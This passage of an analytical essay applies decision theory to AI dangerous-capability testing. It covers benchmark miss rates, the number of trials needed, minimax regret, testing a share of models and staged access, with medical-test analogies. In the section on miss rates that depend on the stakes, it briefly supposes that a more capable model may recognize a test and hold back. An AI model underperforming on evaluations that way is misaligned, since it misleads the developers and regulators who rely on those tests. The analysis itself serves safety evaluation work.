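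So far R has stayed at 2.5. The estimate for the share of the added risk due to one release ran from 1% to 100%, with 20% in the middle. For red-teaming with few false alarms, changing only that share has the following effect:

- At 1%, R is about 0.13. The developer should release the model without testing it, because false alarms and the cost of the test would outweigh the harm it could prevent.
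- At 20%, R is 2.5. The test may or may not be better than withholding the model, depending on its miss rate.
- At 100%, R is 12.5. The limit is 6.2%, below the whole plausible range, so the developer should withhold the model without testing it.

The prior can also reverse the verdict. With everything else at its middle value, R is about 0.1 if the prior is 1% and 40 if the prior is 80%.

For this test, the exact miss rate affects the choice between testing and withholding only if R is between about 1.5 and 7.7. If R is below that range, every plausible miss rate is acceptable to someone who would otherwise withhold, and if R is above it, none is. An expensive study to measure the miss rate might therefore not change the decision.

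### A rare, catastrophic capability

The answer is much clearer if a dangerous model succeeds at most once in 1,000 attempts, attackers can keep trying, and a success would be a catastrophe. A set of 520 prompts would then miss between 59% and nearly 100% of dangerous models. At R = 100, the limit for a developer who would otherwise withhold the model is 0.85%, so the benchmark is far too inaccurate.

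Withholding can also be better at lower stakes. A test that misses 59% of dangerous models is worse than withholding whenever R is above 1.7, even if the test is free and never flags a safe model. The harm rate determines the result here, because no plausible change to the other inputs would make the test better than withholding while the stakes remain catastrophic.

A pass provides very little reassurance in Kaur's comparison of a model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. The likelihood ratio for 520 harmless answers is 0.77, which lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to 7.9%. In the high-stakes example, a developer would need that probability to be below 0.99% before releasing the model.

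If the developer would otherwise release the model, the conclusion is the opposite. At a harm rate of one in 100,000, the benchmark misses 99.5% of dangerous models, which is still below the break-even limit of 99.85% at R = 100. But the benchmark would remove only about 0.5% of the expected loss from releasing those models.

### From a miss rate to a number of trials

A developer can turn a break-even miss rate into a test design. If the only way to miss a dangerous model is to make too few attempts, the number of independent trials needed is

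n = ln(β\*) / ln(1 − q)

where q is the success rate on each attempt. At the 7.6% limit in the high-stakes example, that was about 2,580 trials for a dangerous model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. For the limits in the table of stakes ratios, with a false-alarm rate of 10% and a relative test cost of 5% as before, the numbers are:

| Success rate per attempt | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
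|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 246 | 475 | 704 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,464 | 4,766 | 7,067 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 24,650 | 47,675 | 70,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 247,000 | 477,000 | 707,000 |

Multiplying R by 100 makes the limit 100 times stricter but less than triples the number of trials. Making success ten times rarer requires ten times as many trials. So a simple sampling test can work at very high stakes if the dangerous behavior is fairly common, but it becomes impractical when the behavior is rare enough. Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an illustrative ceiling on what is feasible, and every number in the bottom row exceeds it.

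These numbers are minimums, partly because they assume that the trials are independent. With the same correction for similar prompts, 2,580 independent trials require nearly 8,800 prompts. Sampling several answers to the same prompt is a poor substitute for more prompts. Kaur discusses an older Anthropic model card that reported results for 328 prompts with five answers each. Those 1,640 answers were not 1,640 independent trials, since answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has carried out only one trial.

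More trials also give safe models more chances to fail the test. If a safe model succeeds at the dangerous task once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 2,580 trials flags about 23% of safe models, not the 10% assumed in the high-stakes example. The extra false alarms lower the break-even miss rate, so the developer needs more trials, which cause still more false alarms. This process converges at about 2,760 trials, with a false-alarm rate of 24% and a miss rate of 6.3%, assuming the extra trials cost nothing.

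Finally, more trials don't fix a badly designed test. Suppose weak elicitation makes 5% of dangerous models impossible to catch. With the original 7.6% limit, the developer then needs about 3,600 trials to catch enough of the others. If 10% are impossible to catch, the test can't meet the limit with any number of trials.

### Two safe-looking changes can add up to a reversal

A conclusion can be tested one input at a time by finding the value of each input that would reverse it and judging whether that value is plausible. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes this method. It is a reasonable start, but each check is valid only if every other input is exactly right.

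Take a red-team exercise with R at 2.5, a relative test cost of 13%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%. Its expected loss is 73% of the loss from withholding the model untested. The table shows what happens if the error rates are worse than expected:

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss compared with withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 73% |
| 30% | 10% | 98% |
| 20% | 35% | 98% |
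| 30% | 35% | 123% |

Either change alone leaves the test just worth running, but both together make it clearly worse than withholding every model. Changes in inputs that are multiplied together can have an even larger combined effect. If D and the prior odds are each 50% higher than expected, R rises by 125%.

The spinal-fluid test for Alzheimer's disease studied by Lee and colleagues has the same weakness. In their main analysis, the test cost $11,032 for each healthy year gained, far below their $50,000 limit. With their figures, the simple break-even formula suggests the test would still just be worthwhile if either its detection rate fell from 69.8% to 54% or its false-alarm rate rose from 5.9% to 11%. But when Lee and colleagues made both changes at once, the cost rose to $87,000 per healthy year.

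The test met the $50,000 limit in 72% of 10,000 simulations that varied all the inputs together. A reader who saw only the main result would probably have expected a figure nearer 100%.

Clinical researchers often vary two assumptions at a time. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes plans to do this in two trials, evoke and evoke+, by searching for combinations of assumptions about missing data that would overturn the main result. *On the use of the not‐at‐random fully conditional specification (NARFCS) procedure* tests 25 pairs of assumptions about missing IQ scores in a study of the link between gender and IQ at age 15. Changing the assumption about scores at age 8 made almost no difference to the estimated effect, while the largest change to the assumption about scores at age 15 nearly halved it. Testing pairs of assumptions can therefore show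 which assumption deserves attention, as well as whether changing both could overturn the result.

An AI developer could run a simulation like Lee and colleagues', but the result would be hard to interpret. Many of the ranges for AI are assumptions, and nobody knows which values within them are more likely, so the developer would have to make up the probabilities. If testing were worthwhile in 72% of simulations, that figure would mostly reflect those probabilities.

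### Which verdicts survive?

Higher error rates and costs always count against a test, so we can check whether a verdict holds for every combination of inputs without a simulation. If the test is worth running when all the error rates and costs are at the top of their ranges, it is worth running for every other combination in those ranges. If it is not worth running even when they are all at the bottom, no combination in the ranges makes it worth running.

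This check uses the same miss rates as before. The false-alarm rate is 5% to 41% for the 520-prompt test of a common harm, 10% to 50% for red-teaming, and at most 5% for a human trial. For the rare harm, which is no rarer than one in 100,000, the false-alarm rate is lower than the share of dangerous models the benchmark catches, because safe models give harmful answers even less often than dangerous ones. The relative test cost can reach 13% for the benchmarks and 50% for red-teaming and the trial.

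| Test | If the developer would otherwise release | If the developer would otherwise withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts, common harm | Always worth running if R is above 0.7 | Always worth running if R is below 2.3 |
| Human trial in biology | Always worth running if R is above 1.1 | Never worth running if R is above 17 |
| Expert red-teaming in biology | Always worth running if R is above 2 | Never worth running if R is above 9 |
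| 520 prompts, rare harm | Always worth running if R is above 26 | Never worth running if R is above 1.7 |

The verdict on the test for a common harm holds under both fallbacks if R is between 0.7 and 2.3. This range is narrower than before because the false-alarm rate and the cost can now vary too. For the rare, catastrophic capability, the two fallbacks lead to opposite verdicts, and both verdicts hold if R is above 26.

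In biology, at the middle value of R, red-teaming and the human trial are both better than releasing the model untested for all error rates and costs within these ranges. No conclusion holds if R also varies. R is about 0.001, 2.5 and 3,200 under the low, middle and high estimates of the prior and the relative harms. At the low value, releasing the model without a test is best. At the high value, a developer who is free to withhold the model should do so without relying on either test.

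These verdicts apply to a single test with its current pass mark. A developer could bring the miss rate below the ranges used here by lowering the pass mark or by running two tests that miss different models.

Better measurements would narrow some of the range for R, but part of it comes from disagreement about values. Cruz and Korthauer's assessment of a cancer blood test shows how much this can matter. For the same test and the same group of patients with nonspecific symptoms, the probability that the test was useful was nearly zero if doctors would refer anyone with at least a 2% risk of cancer, but 94.4% if they would refer only those with at least a 5% risk.

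## What should be decided when the plausible range straddles the break-even point?

A decision maker can usually still choose when the test is worth running at one end of the plausible range but not at the other. For one decision about one test, the average miss rate is normally enough to decide. The spread around the average matters when several tests share the same unknown error rate, or when someone could measure the rate before deciding. People who won't put probabilities on the miss rate need another method, which may give a different answer.

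Red-teaming for a biological capability was one of the cases where the plausible range straddled the break-even point. The examples below instead use the high-stakes numbers, with a break-even miss rate of 7.6% and withholding as the fallback. Most of them assume a miss rate between 2% and 30%, an invented range.

### Why the average is usually enough

In the high-stakes example, testing has an expected loss of 10β + 0.14. Because this is linear in β, averaging the loss over the possible miss rates gives the same result as calculating it at the average miss rate. If β is equally likely to be anywhere from 2% to 30%, the average is 16%, so the expected loss is 1.74 from testing and 0.9 from withholding. The decision maker should withhold the model, just as they would if they knew the miss rate was 16%. The loss is also linear in α, so an uncertain false-alarm rate can be replaced by its average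 too.

The decision depends only on whether the average rate, weighted by probability, is above or below 7.6%. If the true rate had to be either 2% or 30%, for instance, testing would be better only if the chance of 2% were more than 80%.

The right procedure is to average the losses and then compare them, because averaging the break-even rates can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose D is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The break-even miss rates are then 15.2% and 5.1%, which average 10.1%, so a test that misses 9% of dangerous models might look good enough. But its expected loss is 1.04, which is worse than withholding, because the average D is still 100 and the break-even rate is still 7.6%.

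### When the miss rate depends on the stakes

The shortcut works only if the miss rate is independent of the prior and of the losses. In general, the average harm from misses is

E[pDβ] = E[pD] × E[β] + Cov(pD, β)

where E means the average and the last term, the covariance, is positive if β tends to be high when pD is high. Suppose β is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, and D is again equally likely to be 50 or 150. The averages are 6% and 100 in every row of the table, but the best action is not always the same.

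| How β and D are related | Expected loss from testing | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.74 | Test |
| More harmful models are harder to catch | 0.94 | Withhold |
| More harmful models are easier to catch | 0.54 | Test |

The miss rate may rise or fall with the stakes. A model capable of doing more harm may also be better at recognizing a test and holding back, but models far beyond the danger threshold should be easier to catch. The miss rate may also be linked to the prior, because a new kind of model may be both more likely to be dangerous and harder to test while testers have little practice with it. Anyone who expects such a link should calculate the loss separately for each case and then average the results.

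### Tests that share an unknown error rate

The average is also not enough when a developer relies on several tests. Suppose β is equally likely to be 5% or 60%, perhaps because nobody knows whether a new method of elicitation works on this kind of model. The average is 32.5%. Three tests all use the method, and once the true rate is fixed, their results are independent. It is tempting to cube 32.5% and conclude that a dangerous model would pass all three only 3.4% of the time. The correct calculation cubes each possible rate first:

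½ × 0.05³ + ½ × 0.60³ ≈ 10.8%

Nearly all of that comes from the case where the method doesn't work. Two misses in a row are evidence for that case, so a dangerous model that has passed the first two tests has about a 60% chance of passing the third.

The mistake can reverse a decision. Suppose each test has a false-alarm rate of 10% and adds 0.05 to the loss, the false alarms are independent, and the developer withholds the model if any test flags it. The expected loss from running all three tests is then 1.47, which is worse than withholding the model without testing, but the wrong figure makes it 0.74, which is better.

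Something similar happens when a regulator uses one test on many models. If ten of them are dangerous, the test will miss 3.25 on average, whether its miss rate is known to be 32.5% or is equally likely to be 5% or 60%. But the chance of missing at least six is about 7% in the first case and 32% in the second. The chance of catching all ten is also higher in the second case, at 30% instead of 2%. These differences matter a lot to a regulator who could cope with a few dangerous releases but not with six, though they don't matter if losses simply add up.

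### How likely is a wrong choice, and how costly?

Break-even analysis encourages people to worry about how close an estimate is to the threshold. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, criticized this habit in medical research. Closeness to the threshold gives some indication of how easily the decision could flip, but it doesn't measure how much worse the wrong choice would be, and the difference is often very small. Felli and Hazen proposed measuring how much better off the decision maker would be, on average, if they learned the unknown value before choosing. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, described this as the chance that the knowledge would change the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does.

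If β is equally likely to be anywhere from 2% to 30%, the decision maker withholds the model. But there is a 20% chance that β is below 7.6%, in which case testing would have been better. Testing would save an average of 0.28 in those cases, so knowing β exactly would be worth 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.056, roughly the cost of running the test once.

Different beliefs about β show how badly the chance of a wrong choice can mislead:

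| Belief about the miss rate | Best action | Chance that the other action is better | Value of knowing β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 6.6% to 8.6%, equally likely | Either | 50% | 0.025 |
| Anywhere from 2% to 30%, equally likely | Withhold | 20% | 0.056 |
| 2% with probability 95%, 60% with probability 5% | Test | 5% | 0.262 |

In the top row, either action is about equally likely to be the better one, but the choice hardly matters because both lose about the same. In the bottom row, running the test is probably right, but if the miss rate turns out to be 60%, running it increases the loss by 5.24. Knowing β is therefore worth about ten times as much in the bottom row as in the top row.

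Felli and Hazen's medical example has the same pattern. Earlier researchers had compared treatments for a throat cancer and found that surgery followed by radiation was best, with a value of 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. They judged this conclusion to be sensitive to five of their inputs. Felli and Hazen calculated that learning any one of the five exactly would be worth less than 1.2% of that value, or about nine days at most. The most valuable single input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which was not among the five. Felli and Hazen had to choose the inputs' probability distributions themselves, and they left the decision maker to judge how many weeks would matter.

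A study of the test can be worth no more than knowing β exactly. Suppose the decision maker with the 2% to 30% range runs the test on positive controls, which are models known to be dangerous, and that these resemble the dangerous models the test is meant to catch. If the test catches ten out of ten, the average estimate of β falls from 16% to 9.5%, which is still above the break-even point of 7.6%. Even a perfect result would leave the decision unchanged, so the study is worthless for this one decision. It would take a perfect score on 16 controls to bring the average below the break-even point, to about 7.4%.

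Sixteen controls is far fewer than the 38 needed to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 7.6%, but someone who only wants the lower expected loss doesn't need that much confidence. However, a perfect score on 16 is unlikely (about 15%) and would reduce the expected loss only slightly, so the study is worth only about 0.004 for a single model. The study makes much more sense if the same test will be used on dozens of later models, because they would all benefit from a study that is run only once.

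### Choosing without probabilities

All of this assumes that someone is willing to assign probabilities to the possible miss rates. Economists call a choice made without such probabilities a decision under ambiguity, as distinct from risk, where the odds are known. In *Diagnostic testing and treatment under ambiguity*, the economist Charles Manski (2013) considered whether a clinician in this position should test a patient or treat immediately. He worked out the best choice under full knowledge, then what a clinician could learn from the available data, and then several ways to choose when the data are incomplete.

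The gaps come partly from medical practice. In *Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty*, Manski (2017) explains that doctors commonly treat a disease aggressively only after a positive test, and otherwise just monitor the patient. Their records then don't show how patients who tested positive would have fared with monitoring alone. Even choosing at random whom to test wouldn't fill that gap. AI developers who restrict every flagged model have the same gap in their records.

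Modest assumptions can narrow the plausible range. A clinician might assume that patients who test negative have better prospects on average than those who test positive. The equivalent assumption for AI testing is that flagged models are at least as likely to be dangerous as models that pass. Few people would dispute this, but it implies only that α + β is at most 100%. That rules out tests that are worse than a coin toss, but it doesn't help decide whether β is above 7.6%.

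The decision maker may have a range for the miss rate but no probabilities. One option is *maximin*, which judges each action by its worst possible result. Another is *minimax regret*, which picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best available action, given the true miss rate.

For the range from 2% to 30%, the figures are:

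| Action | Loss if β is 2% | Loss if β is 30% | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.34 | 3.14 | 2.24 |
| Withhold untested | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Release untested | 10 | 10 | 9.66 |

The worst regret from testing is 3.14 − 0.9 = 2.24, at the top of the range, compared with 0.9 − 0.34 = 0.56 from withholding, at the bottom. Withholding is therefore clearly the better choice, and releasing the model untested is not an option.

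Manski shows that a clinician choosing between two treatments, who knows only a range for the probability of illness, can apply minimax regret by acting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range. The same is true of the miss rate here. The midpoint of its range is 16%, so minimax regret agrees with the earlier calculation that treated every rate in the range as equally likely. If the range were 2% to 12%, the midpoint would be 7%, and minimax regret would favor testing.

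Maximin would still favor withholding. It depends only on the top of the range, so it would reject the test even if β were certain to be between 0% and 8%. The statistician Leonard Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic", according to Manski. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that in a large class of treatment problems, a maximin decision maker can do no better than to ignore all the data.

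### Testing one model in five

A regulator with many similar models has another possibility. Suppose it puts a share s of them through test-then-deploy and withholds the rest. If β is 30%, the average regret per model is 2.24s. If β is 2%, it is 0.56(1 − s). Raising s increases one and reduces the other, so the worst case is mildest when they are equal:

s = 0.56 / (0.56 + 2.24) = 20%

The worst regret is then about 0.45, compared with 0.56 for withholding every model. (The 20% equals the earlier probability that testing is better because both are the part of the range below 7.6%. It is the same number twice, not independent support.)

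In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) gives the general formula and compares this policy to an investor's diversified portfolio. A planner who divides the population is sure to give some people the wrong treatment, but avoids giving it to everyone. Under minimax regret, a planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better always divides the population. A planner who assigns probabilities, and whose losses add up, has no reason to divide. If every miss rate from 2% to 30% is equally likely, the divided policy has an average loss of 1.07, compared with 0.9 for withholding everything. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) offers a separate justification for dividing, by changing how the planner measures regret.

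Manski has found that proposing to assign people to different treatments at random is controversial, because it seems to violate the principle of treating equals equally. He answers that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, even though they end up with different ones. An AI regulator could give the same answer to two companies with equally risky models after a lottery let one take the test and kept the other off the market, but the company that lost might not be satisfied with it.

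A developer with only one model can't divide anything. It could draw lots, with a one-in-five chance of running the test, but it would still end up either testing the model or withholding it. Manski similarly distinguishes a health agency, which can divide its patients between treatments, from a clinician with a single patient, who must pick one.

### Does staged access divide the risk?

Staged access, in which the developer releases the model to some users and withholds it from the rest, may not solve this problem. Manski's argument for dividing patients between treatments assumes that treating one patient affects only that patient. This is reasonable for most non-infectious diseases, but much less so for a dangerous AI model, because one user may be enough to cause the whole harm.

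Suppose 50 people would misuse a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of causing the same catastrophe. With a full release, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5%. If a random fifth of users get access, including ten of the 50, the chance is still 65%. The developer has given up four-fifths of the benefit to remove about a third of the risk. If each attacker's chance were 0.1% instead, the same restriction would remove about four-fifths of the risk, much as it would in the medical case.

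The following table applies this to the high-stakes example. The developer tests the model and, if it passes, gives access to a group that accounts for 20% of the model's benefit. The test costs the same as before.

| Share of full-release harm that remains | Loss if β is 2% | Loss if β is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.92 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 1.39 |
| 3% | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Withhold from everyone | 0.90 | 0.90 |

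If staged access leaves 65% of the harm, it is worse than withholding at every miss rate in the range. It is a poor hedge because it gives up most of the benefit even when the test is good. If it leaves only 3% of the harm, it is better than withholding at every miss rate in the range, so choosing between the two doesn't require an estimate of β.

The choice of users matters far more than their number. A random fifth of the public might include people who would misuse the model, while a fifth made up of vetted hospitals and security teams probably wouldn't include many. Anthropic selects users this way for Mythos. Selection can work very well, but it does so by excluding likely misusers rather than by diversifying risk. Even with selection, limiting the number of users may not much reduce some risks, such as theft of the model's weights.

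Staged access could also help the developer learn. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval* (Manski) describes a planner who faces a new group in each period and applies minimax regret to each one, using what is known at the time. Cassidy and Manski suggested something similar for tuberculosis clinics. A planner who divides each group between treatments also runs an experiment, and can adjust the shares as results come in.

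This works less well for rare catastrophes. If only a quarter of dangerous models would cause visible harm during a limited first stage, a first stage without visible harm is only weak evidence of safety. Manski also assumes that successive groups respond to a treatment in the same way. Successive AI models become more capable, so what a regulator learns about the test from one model may not hold for the next.

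### Aversion to unknown probabilities

Many people dislike not knowing the odds, in addition to disliking risk. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*, and *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022) shows how it changes the probabilities of disease at which doctors should test or treat. When the probability of disease is uncertain, an ambiguity-averse doctor starts testing at a lower level of suspicion, and also starts treating without a test at a lower level. Treatment appeals to such a doctor because it makes the patient's outcome depend less on whether they have the disease.

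If withholding takes the place of treatment, uncertainty about the prior should make an ambiguity-averse decision maker more inclined to test when the fallback is to release, and less inclined when the fallback is to withhold. Both thresholds move in the same direction, so the range of priors that justify a test can grow or shrink, and the paper's analysis doesn't determine which in general.

The effect reverses if doctors know that the patient is ill but don't know how often the treatment fails, which makes them more reluctant to treat. A comparable AI case would be choosing whether to release or withhold a model with safeguards of unknown strength, where ambiguity aversion would favor withholding it. The paper also considers people who dislike not knowing what a test will find. This aversion makes testing less attractive in all the cases the paper examines.

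The paper assumes the test's accuracy is known, but the same reasoning applies when the miss rate, β, is unknown. The loss from testing depends on β, while the loss from releasing or withholding without testing doesn't. Ambiguity about β therefore counts against testing, whether the alternative is to release or to withhold.

For example, suppose β is equally likely to be 1% or 12%. The average is 6.5%, so an ambiguity-neutral decision maker runs the test, with an expected loss of 0.79. A simple way to represent ambiguity aversion is to square the expected loss in each case before averaging, which gives the bad case more weight. The averages are then 0.93 for testing and 0.81 for withholding, so an ambiguity-averse decision maker withholds.

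Economists disagree about whether a regulator should think like this. Some regard ambiguity aversion as a bias that leads people to avoid useful information. Others think it is sensible to be cautious about beliefs that are partly arbitrary. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* cites an argument by Fleurbaey that public regulators shouldn't let their own anxiety about uncertainty affect their decisions. This is persuasive if anxiety is the regulator's only reason for caution. A regulator who withholds a model because six dangerous releases would be more than six times as bad as one has a different reason, and should include that extra harm in the losses used to calculate the break-even point.

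### Regret or probabilities?

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that, under minimax regret, the choice between two actions can depend on a third that nobody would take. Suppose β is between 2% and 14%. The worst regret is 0.64 for testing and 0.56 for withholding, so minimax regret favors withholding. Now add a fast-track release that would lose 0.1 at the low end of the range and 5 at the high end. Its worst regret is 4.1, much worse than either alternative. But because it loses so little at the low end, adding it raises the worst regret from withholding to 0.8. The worst regret from testing stays at 0.64, so minimax regret now favors testing.

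Manski defends the criterion by arguing that an action with a small maximum regret is never far from the best available action, whatever the truth turns out to be. On that view, the answer naturally depends on which other actions are available. It still seems odd for a regulator to change its mind about a test because a company has proposed a reckless alternative, and doing so could give companies a reason to propose such alternatives.

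Minimax regret also doesn't always produce one answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that if the data leave enough unknown, infinitely many policies can be optimal by this criterion, and all of them sometimes choose at random.

Another weakness is that the method uses only the ends of the range. If the highest plausible miss rate were 60% instead of 30%, the share of models to test would fall from 20% to just under 10%, even if hardly anyone believed the higher figure.

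The case against assigning probabilities is that people often have no good basis for them. Manski accepts that the approach is compelling when someone can assign them credibly, but points out that statisticians who favor it have long struggled to advise others on how to do so.

That complaint is fair, but it matters less here than in most problems. A regulator deciding about one test needs only the average miss rate, or just a view on whether it is above or below 7.6%. To use minimax regret, the regulator needs both ends of the range, and experts can disagree about those just as easily.

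If dividing is not an option, going by the average and minimax regret recommend different actions only when the average and the midpoint are on opposite sides of the break-even rate. Suppose the range is still 2% to 30%, but the testers have good reason to think the likely values are mostly near the bottom, with an average of 6%. Going by the average, they should run the test, with an expected loss of 0.74. Under minimax regret, they would withhold the model and lose 0.9, because that method does not use the evidence that high values are unlikely. If that evidence is sound, they should use it. If it is mostly the testers' confidence in their own work, a regulator has good reason to keep withholding the model, because running the test risks a regret of 2.24 for an expected gain of 0.16.
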